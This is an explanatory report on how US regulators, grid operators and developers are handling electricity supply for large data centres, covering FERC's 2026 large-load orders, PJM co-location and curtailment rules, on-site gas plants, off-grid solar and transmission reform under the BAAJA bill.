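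Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged this history in a letter dated 23 October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), but argued that FERC had authority over large loads that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. The department attached a proposal for a national rule, which FERC opened for comment in docket RM26-4. The proposal covered loads above 20 MW, according to K&L Gates' *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025). It would have standardised procedures and contracts, and let engineers study loads together with power plants that share their connection.

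Wright asked for final action by 30 April 2026. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and announced two weeks before the deadline that it would act by the end of June.

### The orders of 18 June 2026

FERC sent separate "show cause" orders to PJM, MISO, SPP and the grid operators in California, New England and New York, rather than issuing a national rule. It acted under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it replace rates and rules that it finds unjust or unreasonable. In each order, FERC preliminarily found that the operator's tariff appeared to be unjust or unreasonable because it lacked clear provisions for large loads. The operators had 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes, and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*.

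| | Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | FERC orders, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Above 20 MW | 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, though operators may justify another definition |
| Form | One national rule | Six orders, each leading to regional rules |
| Reach | Transmission providers under FERC's jurisdiction | Six regional grid operators and their transmission owners |
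| What FERC would regulate | The large load's connection to the transmission system | The study and terms of the transmission service used to supply the load |

In its order to PJM, FERC suggested that utilities or the grid operator should accept applications at any time and finish each study within 60 to 90 days. Engineers would have to consider equipment that gets more capacity from existing lines, such as sensors that let a line carry more power in cool or windy weather. If they chose a conventional upgrade instead, they would have to explain why. FERC also asked for interruptible service for flexible customers, a faster process for plants that serve nearby large loads, and clearer information about upgrade costs.

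The orders leave out much of the country because they do not bind utilities outside the six regions. The areas left out include parts of Arizona, Utah and Georgia where developers have proposed many data centres, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction. FERC encouraged other utilities to propose similar changes. It also kept docket RM26-4 open, so a national rule remains possible.

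Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. The Energy Department still publicly welcomed the orders. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reported that FERC commissioner David LaCerte had warned that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to act.

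Separate orders can produce results sooner than a national rule, but Bracewell warns that the regions may end up with different definitions and studies. The law firm Willkie expects the orders to have little immediate effect but to shorten waits in the long term (*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026).

### The dispute over federal and state authority

The argument for federal control of large-load connections begins with FERC's authority over interstate transmission. A large data centre changes power flows across a region, and the upgrades it needs can raise transmission rates for customers in other states. JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Address Large Load Interconnection Procedures* describes the Energy Department's argument that large loads need the same protection as generators, for which FERC already sets minimum connection terms to prevent discrimination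 by transmission owners. The department also argued that large-load connections directly affect wholesale rates, and that states would keep control of retail sales and power plants.

State regulators objected that the distinction would not work in practice. Connecting a customer is an ordinary part of retail service, and a utility that must connect a data centre by a set date must also find power for it. A federal timetable could therefore force decisions about new plants and rates that state commissions are supposed to make. Critics saw the proposal as an intrusion into retail regulation, according to Bracewell (2025).

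Court precedent supports part of each argument. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority over transmission that a retail customer buys separately from its electricity. It also let FERC decline to regulate transmission that a utility sells together with electricity as a single retail service. Many data centres buy power this way, so the case does not settle who controls their connections.

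In June, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study the transmission service that a utility needs to supply a large load. These studies determine which upgrades are necessary, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates that FERC regulates. FERC said states would still decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may make them and where a data centre may be built. It did not rule on the hardest question, which is whether it has authority over other aspects of adding large loads.

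White & Case notes that FERC expressly declined to assert new jurisdiction over large-load connections. This makes the orders harder to challenge, and analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said FERC had shielded itself from litigation for now. But even with a faster study, a region may not have enough power plants to supply the customer. The question of jurisdiction arose again when PJM tried to decide which data centres should lose power first in a shortage.

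### The October ruling and the November filings

PJM is short of generation as well as transmission. Its capacity auctions pay plants to be available when demand is high. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of the region's reliability requirement, according to FERC (2026). In 2025, PJM's members considered 12 proposals for dealing with large loads, but none won a supermajority in an advisory vote. The board drew up its own plan in January 2026. Under that plan, data centres could bring new generation to match their demand, and some that did not would face curtailment before PJM used its usual emergency measures.

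FERC rejected most of PJM's resulting proposal on 9 October 2026, including an interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules. It ruled that curtailing large loads that lacked matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). In March, FERC had denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted PJM to have authority to refuse loads it could not serve reliably. FERC reasoned that PJM must identify capacity shortfalls but need not solve them, RTO Insider reported.

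FERC's October decision is probably consistent with its June request that PJM consider interruptible service, because the reasons for interrupting customers differed. In June, FERC described customers who would accept limits while waiting for network upgrades, which are part of the transmission system. The PJM plan rejected in October made curtailment depend on whether a customer had new generation, and the Federal Power Act leaves generation largely to the states.

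Five grid operators filed new plans with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The main filings came on 16 November, when a full 90-day pause would have ended. PJM proposed the largest change, a single one-year review of new plants and large loads. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

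Under PJM's Fast Energization plan, applicants would first go through quick rounds of screening to get an early idea of their costs. They would then decide whether to meet financial and readiness requirements that are stricter than today's and apply sooner. The plan also includes new transmission services for large loads. PJM (2026) says it would cut the projected study time from two years to one. Building grid upgrades would take additional time.

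Studying plants and loads together can show that an upgrade is unnecessary. Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW plant beside a 300 MW data centre. If engineers study each one alone, they may find that the plant would overload the lines leaving the area and that the data centre would overload the lines coming in. When both are running, little power has to travel on those lines. The benefit is smaller for a solar farm, because the data centre will still need power from elsewhere at night unless it has enough batteries or can cut its demand.

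Corporate energy buyers nevertheless oppose PJM's version. Miller (2026), who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow both new plants and customer connections. The association's members have an interest in getting data centres connected. In a combined study, a data centre's withdrawal could force restudies for nearby plants, and vice versa. PJM is relying on early financial commitments to prevent this, but its fast-track plants withdrew at about the usual rate even though they had been carefully selected. PJM has asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments and to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

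### Accepting curtailment to connect sooner

In the earlier example, two lines could safely supply an extra 150 MW at the local peak. When demand from other customers falls to 200 MW, the same lines can supply the data centre's full 300 MW, even if one line fails. If the data centre agreed to reduce its demand in the busiest hours, it could open before the third line was built. If automatic controls could cut its demand within moments of a line failure, the data centre might rarely have to reduce its use.

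Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated the national potential of this approach in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that account for about 95% of US peak demand. For each region, they treated past summer and winter peaks as the limits of what the existing system could serve. They added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above those limits as curtailment. They increased the new load until curtailment reached a chosen share of the new load's annual electricity use, which gave the amount each region could add.

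| Share of the new load's annual electricity curtailed | New load the regions could add | Average hours a year with some curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Most of these cuts would be partial. Half a percent of a year's electricity equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown, but the cuts would be spread over 177 hours, so the average reduction would be about a quarter. The average cut at this level would last about two hours.

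Even the lowest figure, 76 GW, is larger than the 52 GW growth in average data-centre demand the Berkeley forecast implies between 2024 and 2030. But the study measures the spare capacity of whole regions and does not model the transmission lines inside them. A region may have spare generation while the lines to a particular data centre are full. Developers also strongly favour some regions over others. Norris and colleagues found room for 18 GW in PJM at 0.5% curtailment, well below the 30 GW of data-centre growth PJM forecasts.

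Another objection is that a power system may not be able to run near its past peak for many more hours. Plants need maintenance in spring and autumn, some have retired since the period studied, and others may fail during a cold spell. Some shortages would also last longer than the two-hour average. The 76 GW figure is therefore better understood as a rough estimate of unused capacity than as an amount utilities could connect immediately.

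Data-centre owners may also be unwilling to leave expensive chips idle. In Phoenix, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested software that slowed or paused less urgent work on a cluster of 256 AI chips (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). It cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during high demand, while more important jobs still met their performance targets. The cut was about as deep as the average in the Duke study and lasted longer. However, 256 chips use well under a megawatt, and a data centre answering users' requests has less work to postpone than one training a model.

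*Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a later modelling study by Camus Energy, the modelling firm encoord and Princeton researchers, included the transmission lines missing from the Duke study. It found that large data centres at six possible sites in PJM could open three to five years sooner if they combined flexible connections with capacity supplied by the customer. This is stronger evidence about local grids than the Duke study provides, but it covers only a few sites, and Camus, which sells grid software, would benefit from wider use of flexible connections.

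### Non-firm service in SPP and PJM

With firm service, the grid operator plans enough transmission to supply the customer even when the system is under stress. Non-firm service lets the operator cut the supply when capacity is short. On 5 June 2026, FERC approved a non-firm service in SPP called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service.

A utility can use the service to supply a data centre before it has arranged enough generation or SPP has finished the network upgrades. SPP delivers power when the system has spare capacity and can otherwise curtail the part of the load that is on this service. The arrangement can last at most seven years. SPP set this limit to encourage utilities to arrange permanent supplies, and a data centre that still has none when the term ends could face a serious problem.

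PJM's equivalents came from a case about data centres beside power plants, which the next section covers. Interim service lets a customer draw interruptible power until the upgrades it needs are finished, then moves it to ordinary firm service. During interim service, the customer pays normal transmission rates but no capacity charge, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Standby or Stand Firm*.

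A customer can instead choose firm service up to a fixed limit. For example, a 300 MW data centre with 200 MW of dependable on-site supply could contract for 100 MW from the grid. PJM would then plan transmission for only 100 MW, and the data centre would face penalties if it drew more. PJM also offers a non-firm version. Customers using any of these options must install controls that keep their demand within the approved level. In June, FERC asked PJM to explain why large loads elsewhere on the grid should not have the same choices.

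### Effects on clean supply

A data centre that connects after a 90-day study and brief construction may open years before a new solar farm or reactor can supply it. In the meantime, much of its electricity will come from existing gas and coal plants. Several companies and state regulators told FERC that prices could rise if large loads connected faster than new generation.

Flexible connections can reduce the need for new power plants that run only at peak, many of which would burn gas. The effect on emissions depends on how a data centre reduces its demand on the grid. Postponing computing work or using batteries charged with clean power adds little pollution, while switching to diesel generators produces emissions close to where people live.

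Rules that reward customers for bringing new generation address the supply problem more directly. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for an emergency auction to buy new capacity. They wanted utilities to pay for it if their new data centres had neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to curtailment. SPP already offers faster connection to plants that serve only a large load no more than two substations away, and it studies them separately from the ordinary queue.

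As with the fast lanes for power plants, these rules can favour gas because of how they count capacity. Suppose a 500 MW data centre must bring 500 MW that will be available at peak. If the grid operator credits gas plants with 75% of their rated capacity, four-hour batteries with 50% and solar farms with 10%, the developer would need to build about 670 MW of gas, 1,000 MW of batteries or 5,000 MW of solar. Reactors and geothermal plants would receive high credit, but few could open in time. SPP's distance limit makes solar harder still, because the developer must find a large area of land near the data centre.

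Better studies could help clean projects without giving them special treatment. Eolian, a battery developer, told FERC that engineers studying one of its PJM projects had left out demand expected nearby. The resulting upgrade bill was so high that the project was cancelled, although Eolian said the project could have served that demand reliably. If PJM's combined study works as planned, engineers will include the new data centres when they calculate how much such a project owes for grid upgrades.

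## Power plants built beside data centres or off the grid

A developer can shorten or avoid the wait for a grid connection by putting the power plant on the same site as the data centre. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants for US data centres, totalling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 GW was operating, and another 15.8 GW was under construction. In theory, off-grid solar is possible and not much more expensive, but nobody has yet built it for a large data centre.

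### Three arrangements

A data centre can be built beside an existing plant, often a nuclear one, and take power that used to go to the grid. A developer can also build a new plant on the data centre's site and connect the site to the grid for backup or to sell spare power. In a third arrangement, neither the plant nor the data centre is connected to the grid.

| Arrangement | What it can avoid | What remains |
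|---|---|---|
| Beside an existing plant | Building and licensing a new plant, and its place in the queue | A new study and revised terms for the plant's connection, transmission service, zoning for the data centre |
| New plant with a grid connection | Some network upgrades, if the site limits what it sends and draws | Both grid connections, and every permit for the new plant |
| No grid connection | Both grid connections and their studies | Air permits for gas, zoning, state siting approval, any federal land, wildlife or reactor approval |

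State utility law can also block an off-grid project. A company can usually generate power freely for its own use, but one that sells power to a neighbour may count as a public utility, and many states give the local utility the sole right to serve customers in its territory.

### The co-location dispute in PJM

In March 2024, Amazon bought a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from the plant's owner, Talen, which agreed to supply up to 960 MW directly. The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 MW of co-located demand, and PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising this to 480 MW. Two utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers.

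FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one on 1 November 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this plant needed terms that differed from the standard agreement. The decision did not ban co-location, but it left developers without a clear way to get a larger project approved. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen announced a bigger deal for up to 1,920 MW and agreed to switch to an ordinary grid connection.

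By then FERC had opened a wider case, questioning in February 2025 whether PJM's tariff was lawful without clear rules for co-location. On 18 December 2025 it ruled that the tariff was unlawful. Transmission owners had been treating similar projects differently, according to FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). The December order required someone to take transmission service on behalf of each co-located data centre, and created the interim, firm and non-firm services described in the previous section. A plant owner that wants to supply a data centre without transmission service must disconnect from PJM entirely, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025).

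The order also made it easier to connect a new plant that will serve a data centre beside it. For example, the developer of a 500 MW plant next to a 400 MW data centre can ask to send only 100 MW to the grid. If engineers then find that the plant needs few or no upgrades, PJM can speed up the study. The plant must be able to cut its output quickly if the data centre suddenly stops drawing power.

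PJM filed its plan to comply in February 2026. On 18 June, FERC accepted part of the plan and rejected part. It also settled many of the terms of the new services and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to file revisions. FERC raised co-location with the other regional grid operators in its large-load orders the same day.

### What a co-located customer owes the grid

If a 500 MW data centre takes all its power from the reactor next door and the reactor trips, the data centre must either shut down within moments or draw 500 MW from the grid. If it expects to draw from the grid, PJM needs enough lines and power plants to serve it, even if it does so only a few days a year. The site also benefits from services that other customers help to fund, including regulation, which balances supply and demand from second to second, and black start, which restarts the grid after a blackout.

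PJM's old rules let utilities subtract on-site generation from a customer's peak demand when calculating transmission charges. If a reactor supplied a data centre next door, the utility could owe nothing for the data centre's transmission, although PJM would have to serve the data centre if the reactor failed. FERC found that this was unfair and that it threatened reliability, since PJM's planning left out some of the demand it had to serve. FERC kept the old treatment for customers below a size threshold, gave others a three-year transition, and protected some existing contracts.

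Developers reply that a data centre with its own backup, and controls that keep it from drawing on the grid in an emergency, doesn't impose the same costs as an ordinary customer. Charging it for its full 500 MW, they say, would make it pay for lines and plants it has agreed not to use. FERC accepted much of this argument and ruled that charging for full demand was one reasonable option but not the only one. The compromise seems sound as long as the controls work and the penalties for exceeding the limit are high enough to deter breaches.

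Another problem with co-location beside an existing plant is that it adds demand without adding supply. When a data centre takes a reactor's output, other plants, often gas, must replace that output for everyone else. A data centre of the same size elsewhere on the grid would have the same effect, so this is more a reason to build new clean plants than to oppose co-location. PJM's capacity shortage makes the need for new plants pressing.

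### Why on-site power has mostly meant gas

Developers build these plants mainly to get power sooner. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from the energy data firm Cleanview, estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a one-month delay costs at least $800,000 per megawatt in lost revenue, about as much as a year of electricity for one megawatt of constant demand at $90 per megawatt-hour. Developers will therefore accept expensive power if it comes early.

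Developers will also accept inefficient generators. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, are the most efficient choice for constant demand, but manufacturers can deliver few of them soon. Developers have instead bought truck-mounted generators, large piston engines and turbines derived from aircraft engines. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's site in Abilene, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. The turbines cost $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW, or about $1,030 per kilowatt before installation.

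Gas equipment also needs little land and can run at any hour, and some states have made it easier to approve. Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants in 2025, with no public notice or hearing. New Mexico exempted operators of self-contained power systems from its renewable energy requirements.

Many announced plants will never open. In June, Thomas found that 60% of the planned capacity had only been announced or was in early planning. He forecast that about 3 GW would be operating by the end of 2026, but the total had already passed that by October. A change in how Cleanview tracks projects may explain some of the rise, though Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, also reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June.

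The plants could emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 if developers build everything they have planned, according to a BloombergNEF estimate reported by Newsroom America. Supplying the same data centres from the grid would emit 152 million tons less, but still more than half as much as the plants, because the grid also burns a lot of gas and coal. Higher estimates, such as the headline figure in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), probably count the plants' total emissions without subtracting what the grid would have emitted.

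Some sites may use gas only until they are connected to the grid. Amazon plans an off-grid campus in Pecos County, Texas, with a gas plant of up to 7.65 GW. It says it designed the site to move to grid service later (Thomas 2026, *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*). But a company that has paid for a plant that large has a strong reason to keep running it.

### Air permits and the xAI turbines

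An off-grid gas plant doesn't need the grid operator's approval, but it still needs an air permit. A state or local agency usually issues the permit under the Clean Air Act, and the developer needs it before construction starts. A plant with high emissions must use the best available pollution controls and show that it will not push local air beyond federal limits. The public can comment on the permit. A developer can often qualify for a simpler permit by accepting a binding cap on fuel use or running hours, but a plant that must run all year would struggle to stay under the cap.

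Permitting can be much faster than a grid study. The developer of the Pecos County site applied in August 2025, and Texas issued the permit in January 2026. The permit allows the plant to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If it emitted that much, it would be the country's largest single source.

The best-known dispute involves xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX. In June 2024, it began bringing gas generators to its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and it switched on the first AI chips about four months after site work began. It ran dozens of turbines without air permits. The company and the county health department said that temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed on a site for less than a year. Environmental and civil rights groups argued that the turbines amounted to a power plant even though they were portable, and that federal law required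 a permit before it ran.

The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, a year after the first ones arrived. By then xAI was preparing a second site, with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By mid-2026, the two sites had about 1,500 MW of gas turbines operating, most of the on-site capacity then running at US data centres. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that the pollution fell most heavily on mainly Black neighbourhoods. The legal fight was still going on in November 2026.

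Other developers have had less success. Gas is often the fastest choice, but it needs its own approvals, which can fail late in a project. Nebius, which is building a data centre for Microsoft in Vineland, New Jersey, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW on-site plant. Seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion contract depend on that plant. In New Mexico, the state blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW plant for OpenAI and Oracle.

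### Off-grid solar

A December 2024 study by staff at the payments company Stripe, the software firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids tested whether solar could power data centres off the grid. It modelled a site where solar panels supply the data centre and charge batteries by day. Gas generators large enough to carry the whole load run when the sun and batteries fall short. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, also sets out the case for this approach.

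Powering a site with large gas turbines alone would cost an estimated $86 per megawatt-hour. Getting 44% of its electricity from solar would cost slightly more, and getting 90% would cost $109. At 44%, solar adds little to the cost because the data centre uses most of the solar power as the panels produce it. Reaching 90% takes enough batteries to last the night and extra panels for cloudy days and winter.

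At 90% solar, the extra $23 per megawatt-hour comes to about $200,000 a year for each megawatt, or around 2% of Thomas's revenue estimate. If solar let a data centre open one month sooner, that month's revenue would cover the extra cost for about four years. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why developers choose gas.

Land is a bigger obstacle. Solar panels in the sunniest parts of the Southwest average about 30% of their maximum output, so a constant 1 GW load would need at least 3 GW of panels to get 90% of its electricity from solar. At six acres per megawatt, that is 18,000 acres, an area larger than Manhattan, before allowing for losses. The study found enough suitable land in the Southwest for more than 1,200 GW of data centres, but little of it is near where developers have been building.

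They estimated that a large site could be operating in around two years. But they allowed one to two years to acquire and permit the land and another one to two years to build, so two years is the fast end of the range unless the stages overlap. That is still faster than many grid connections, but much slower than xAI's trucks. Scale Microgrids also develops this kind of system, so it would benefit if more companies adopted the idea.

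Costs and equipment supply have changed since the study. The early end of the solar tax credits raises the cost of solar, but the large, efficient turbines in the comparison are now hard to buy, so the alternative is often a more expensive, more polluting machine. A newer preprint, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, compares grid-connected and off-grid systems and criticises plans that ignore delays in both grid connections and turbine deliveries.

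Real projects are still either small or connected to the grid. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries. They have since worked with the solar firm Erthos on off-grid power for smaller data centres, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Google has announced a much larger site in Texas, where AES plans to connect an 850 MW data centre to 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* argues that this is faster than building gas plants, although the announcement alone doesn't prove it. The site also uses the grid, so Google doesn't have to pay for enough batteries and generators to cover every calm night.

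*Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* (Allsup, 2026) reported in September that solar developers believed the market was slowly starting to swing back from gas.

### Exempting off-grid suppliers from utility law

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the DATA Act in January 2026 to free off-grid suppliers from federal electricity regulation. The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), as it is formally titled, would create a category called consumer-regulated electric utilities. To qualify, a supplier must serve only demand that no retailer has served before and have no physical connection to the grid, even for backup. It would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, including rate regulation and reliability standards, but would lose the exemption as soon as it connected to the grid. Environmental, zoning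 and permitting laws would still apply. The bill was pending at the end of July, according to a list kept by ACEG (2026), a group that campaigns for more transmission.

The bill would probably change less than its supporters suggest. A power system that is not connected to the interstate grid and sells only to retail customers is already largely outside FERC's authority. State law on who may sell power is the harder barrier, and the bill exempts suppliers only from federal rules.

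Several states have acted on that barrier. New Hampshire exempted off-grid providers from its utility laws in 2025 but kept its siting rules and bars providers from crossing a public road or right-of-way, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXXIV*. That restricts a provider to a single block of land, which would be awkward for a solar farm of thousands of acres. Maryland's exemption, *Public Utilities* (2026), covers providers that start after 1 October 2026 and still requires state approval to build a plant. Colorado legislators considered a similar bill limited to non-residential customers.

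Supporters say the exemptions let new industry arrive without raising anyone else's bills. Fisher and Abi Nader (2026) make this case in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Their example is a Meta campus in Ohio with a 200 MW on-site gas plant.

Critics doubt that many customers would qualify, because most want the grid as backup. Amazon's Texas site would lose the federal exemption when it moved to grid service, as planned. The energy consultant Rao Konidena, cited by Utility Dive, also warned that if large customers leave the grid, households and small businesses will have to cover more of its fixed costs. That objection is weaker for a new data centre that never used the grid, although other customers still lose the contribution it might have made. Off-grid gas plants can also push up the price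 of gas for the roughly 60% of households that heat or cook with it.

Pomerantz, of the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, blames slow utilities for the trend and would offer data centres faster grid access if they pay in ways that benefit other customers. The GRID Act, a Senate bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley (unrelated to the GRID Power Act on generator queues), would instead require new data centres to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. Unless solar and batteries became much easier to build at that scale, such a law would keep data centres dependent on the gas plants that developers now describe as temporary.

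## Building transmission lines and deciding who pays

A data centre on the grid can use wind or solar power from hundreds of miles away if the transmission lines in between have room for it, but often they don't. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that BAAJA's supporters and opponents both regarded the shortage of high-voltage lines as the chief barrier to new solar, wind and storage. The strongest winds blow across the Great Plains and the best sun is in the Southwest, while some of the largest clusters of data centres are in Virginia and Ohio. Gas plants depend less on new lines, because a pipeline can bring their fuel to a site near the customer.

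Wind and solar developers pay for some network upgrades when they connect, but no single project can afford a line across several states. Planners must agree that such a line is worth building and decide where it should start and end. Each state it crosses must usually approve the route. Unless the developer can sell the line's capacity directly to power buyers, regulators must also decide which utilities' customers will pay. SunZia, a line that carries New Mexico wind power towards Arizona and California, took nearly two decades to get through permitting and lawsuits.

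### How Missouri held up the Grain Belt Express

State regulators decide whether a line can be built, and their approval usually lets the developer take land, with compensation, from owners who refuse to sell. They judge the line mainly by what it does for their own state. This makes it hard to get approval for a line that crosses a state without delivering much power there, even if the wider region would benefit.

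The Grain Belt Express was planned as a nearly 800-mile line to carry 4,000 MW of wind power from Kansas through Missouri and Illinois to the Indiana border. Regulators in Kansas and Indiana had approved it by the end of 2013, and the developer applied in Missouri in March 2014. Missouri would have received 500 MW of the power. In July 2015 its utility commission rejected the line, finding that the developer had not shown that the benefits to Missouri outweighed the burden on landowners. Illinois approved its section four months later, but the line could not reach Illinois without crossing Missouri.

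The developer applied again, but the commission rejected the line a second time in August 2017, citing a court ruling that counties along the route had to consent first. Missouri's Supreme Court overturned that decision in July 2018. The commission approved the line in March 2019, five years after the first application. By then an Illinois court had struck down that state's approval, and Illinois regulators did not grant a new one until March 2023.

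### Earlier federal attempts

The developer of an interstate gas pipeline needs one main certificate from FERC, which also gives the developer the right to take land. In 2005, Congress gave FERC a much weaker power, known as backstop siting authority, over electricity lines. FERC could permit certain lines that a state had held up, but only within a corridor that the Energy Department had designated after studying grid congestion. FERC has never used this authority, according to the Congressional Research Service.

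Two court rulings limited FERC's power to approve transmission lines in place of the states. The Energy Department designated two large transmission corridors in 2007. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could act when a state failed to decide, but not when it refused, and in 2011 another appeals court threw out both corridors. Congress changed the law in 2021 so that FERC could also override a refusal, but developers could still apply to FERC only for lines in a designated corridor.

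FERC has also tried to improve planning. Since 2011 it has required neighbouring regions to coordinate, but not to produce a joint plan, and they have rarely agreed on one. Order 1920, issued in May 2024, requires grid operators and utilities to plan at least 20 years ahead, count a standard set of benefits and propose how to divide the costs. It is too recent to have produced many lines, and it applies mainly to lines within a region. It also leaves states in control of routes, so a line like the Grain Belt Express could still fail after planners had approved it.

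### BAAJA's transmission provisions

Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies told St. John that BAAJA is the first reform to change how lines are planned, permitted and paid for all at once. Much of the detailed analysis describes the bill as introduced in September. An amendment of 77 pages in November strengthened the transmission title, according to Roberts (2026), in *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?*

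#### Federal permits

A developer can now ask FERC for a permit if the state has neither approved nor rejected the line after a year. If this rule had applied to the Grain Belt Express, its developer could have gone to FERC in March 2015, four months before Missouri's first refusal.

The act also sets criteria for which lines can get a federal permit, according to Lala (2026) in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, written for the think tank Center for Public Enterprise. Lala describes the Energy Department's corridor designations only as a way to make regions eligible for public financing. This suggests that a developer no longer needs a corridor designation to apply for a permit, which would remove the main reason the 2005 authority went unused. The line would still need federal environmental review, though, because a FERC permit is a federal action.

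The Senate passed a follow-up bill on 3 December that would add protections for landowners. FERC could require permit holders to restore damaged land, and would have to order repairs at the company's expense if the company failed to comply. Developers would also have to log their communications with landowners. According to Johnson (2026), *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, the House is likely to vote on the bill around 8 December, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

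#### Planning between regions

BAAJA requires grid planners to plan lines between regions as well as within them. Lines between regions are easy to overlook because each region tends to count only its own benefits. Suppose a line costs $2 billion and would save customers $1.5 billion in one region and $1.2 billion in the next. Neither region would build it alone, but together they would gain a net $700 million.

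#### Dividing the cost

Federal courts require each group of customers to pay for a line roughly in proportion to the benefits it receives. If the two regions split the $2 billion in proportion to their savings, the first would pay about $1.11 billion and the second about $890 million. But the second region has a reason to understate its benefits. If it persuaded regulators that it would save only $600 million, its share would fall to about $570 million. If both regions did this, the line might no longer appear worth building.

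BAAJA sets out a federal framework for cost allocation, which Lala expects to give FERC firmer legal support for ambitious decisions. Josh Harder, a California Democrat who backed the bill, called cost-sharing "by far probably the most important part" (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*). He is probably right for lines between regions, because a developer with a permit but no way to recover its costs can't finance construction.

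#### Existing routes

Utilities can often add capacity by reconductoring, which means hanging new wires on existing towers. Many advanced wires have a light composite core instead of a steel one, which leaves room for more aluminium and makes the wires sag less when they heat up under heavy use. BAAJA exempts some reconductoring projects from NEPA review, on the reasoning that agencies have already studied the environmental effects of the route.

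A 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that using such wires widely could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035, St. John reports. For data centres that need power within a few years, this may be the act's most useful transmission provision, because it avoids most disputes over routes. It helps most on shorter lines, where heat limits how much power a line can carry. On very long lines, voltage and stability often set a lower limit, which new wires do little to raise. Reconductoring also cannot connect places that have no line between them.

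#### Advanced equipment

FERC must also write a rule requiring advanced transmission technologies, such as weather-based line sensors and devices that shift power from crowded lines to emptier ones. Utilities have had little financial reason to install them, since most earn a return on the money they invest, so a $500 million line brings in far more profit than $10 million of sensors. The same incentive can lead utilities to favour local lines that few outsiders review. The bill's transmission provisions also aim to reduce inefficient utility investment, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

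#### Expected effects

Studies by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, Rhodium Group and Resources for the Future found that the transmission reforms would lower costs and emissions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the act, expected "real but modest" climate benefits. Its president warned that the new lines could carry power from fossil fuels. Any line can, but long lines help remote wind and solar farms more than gas plants, which can already be built close to customers.

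The whole act would lower residential bills by only $3 to $6 a month, and not for years, according to estimates from Rhodium and Resources for the Future cited in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026).

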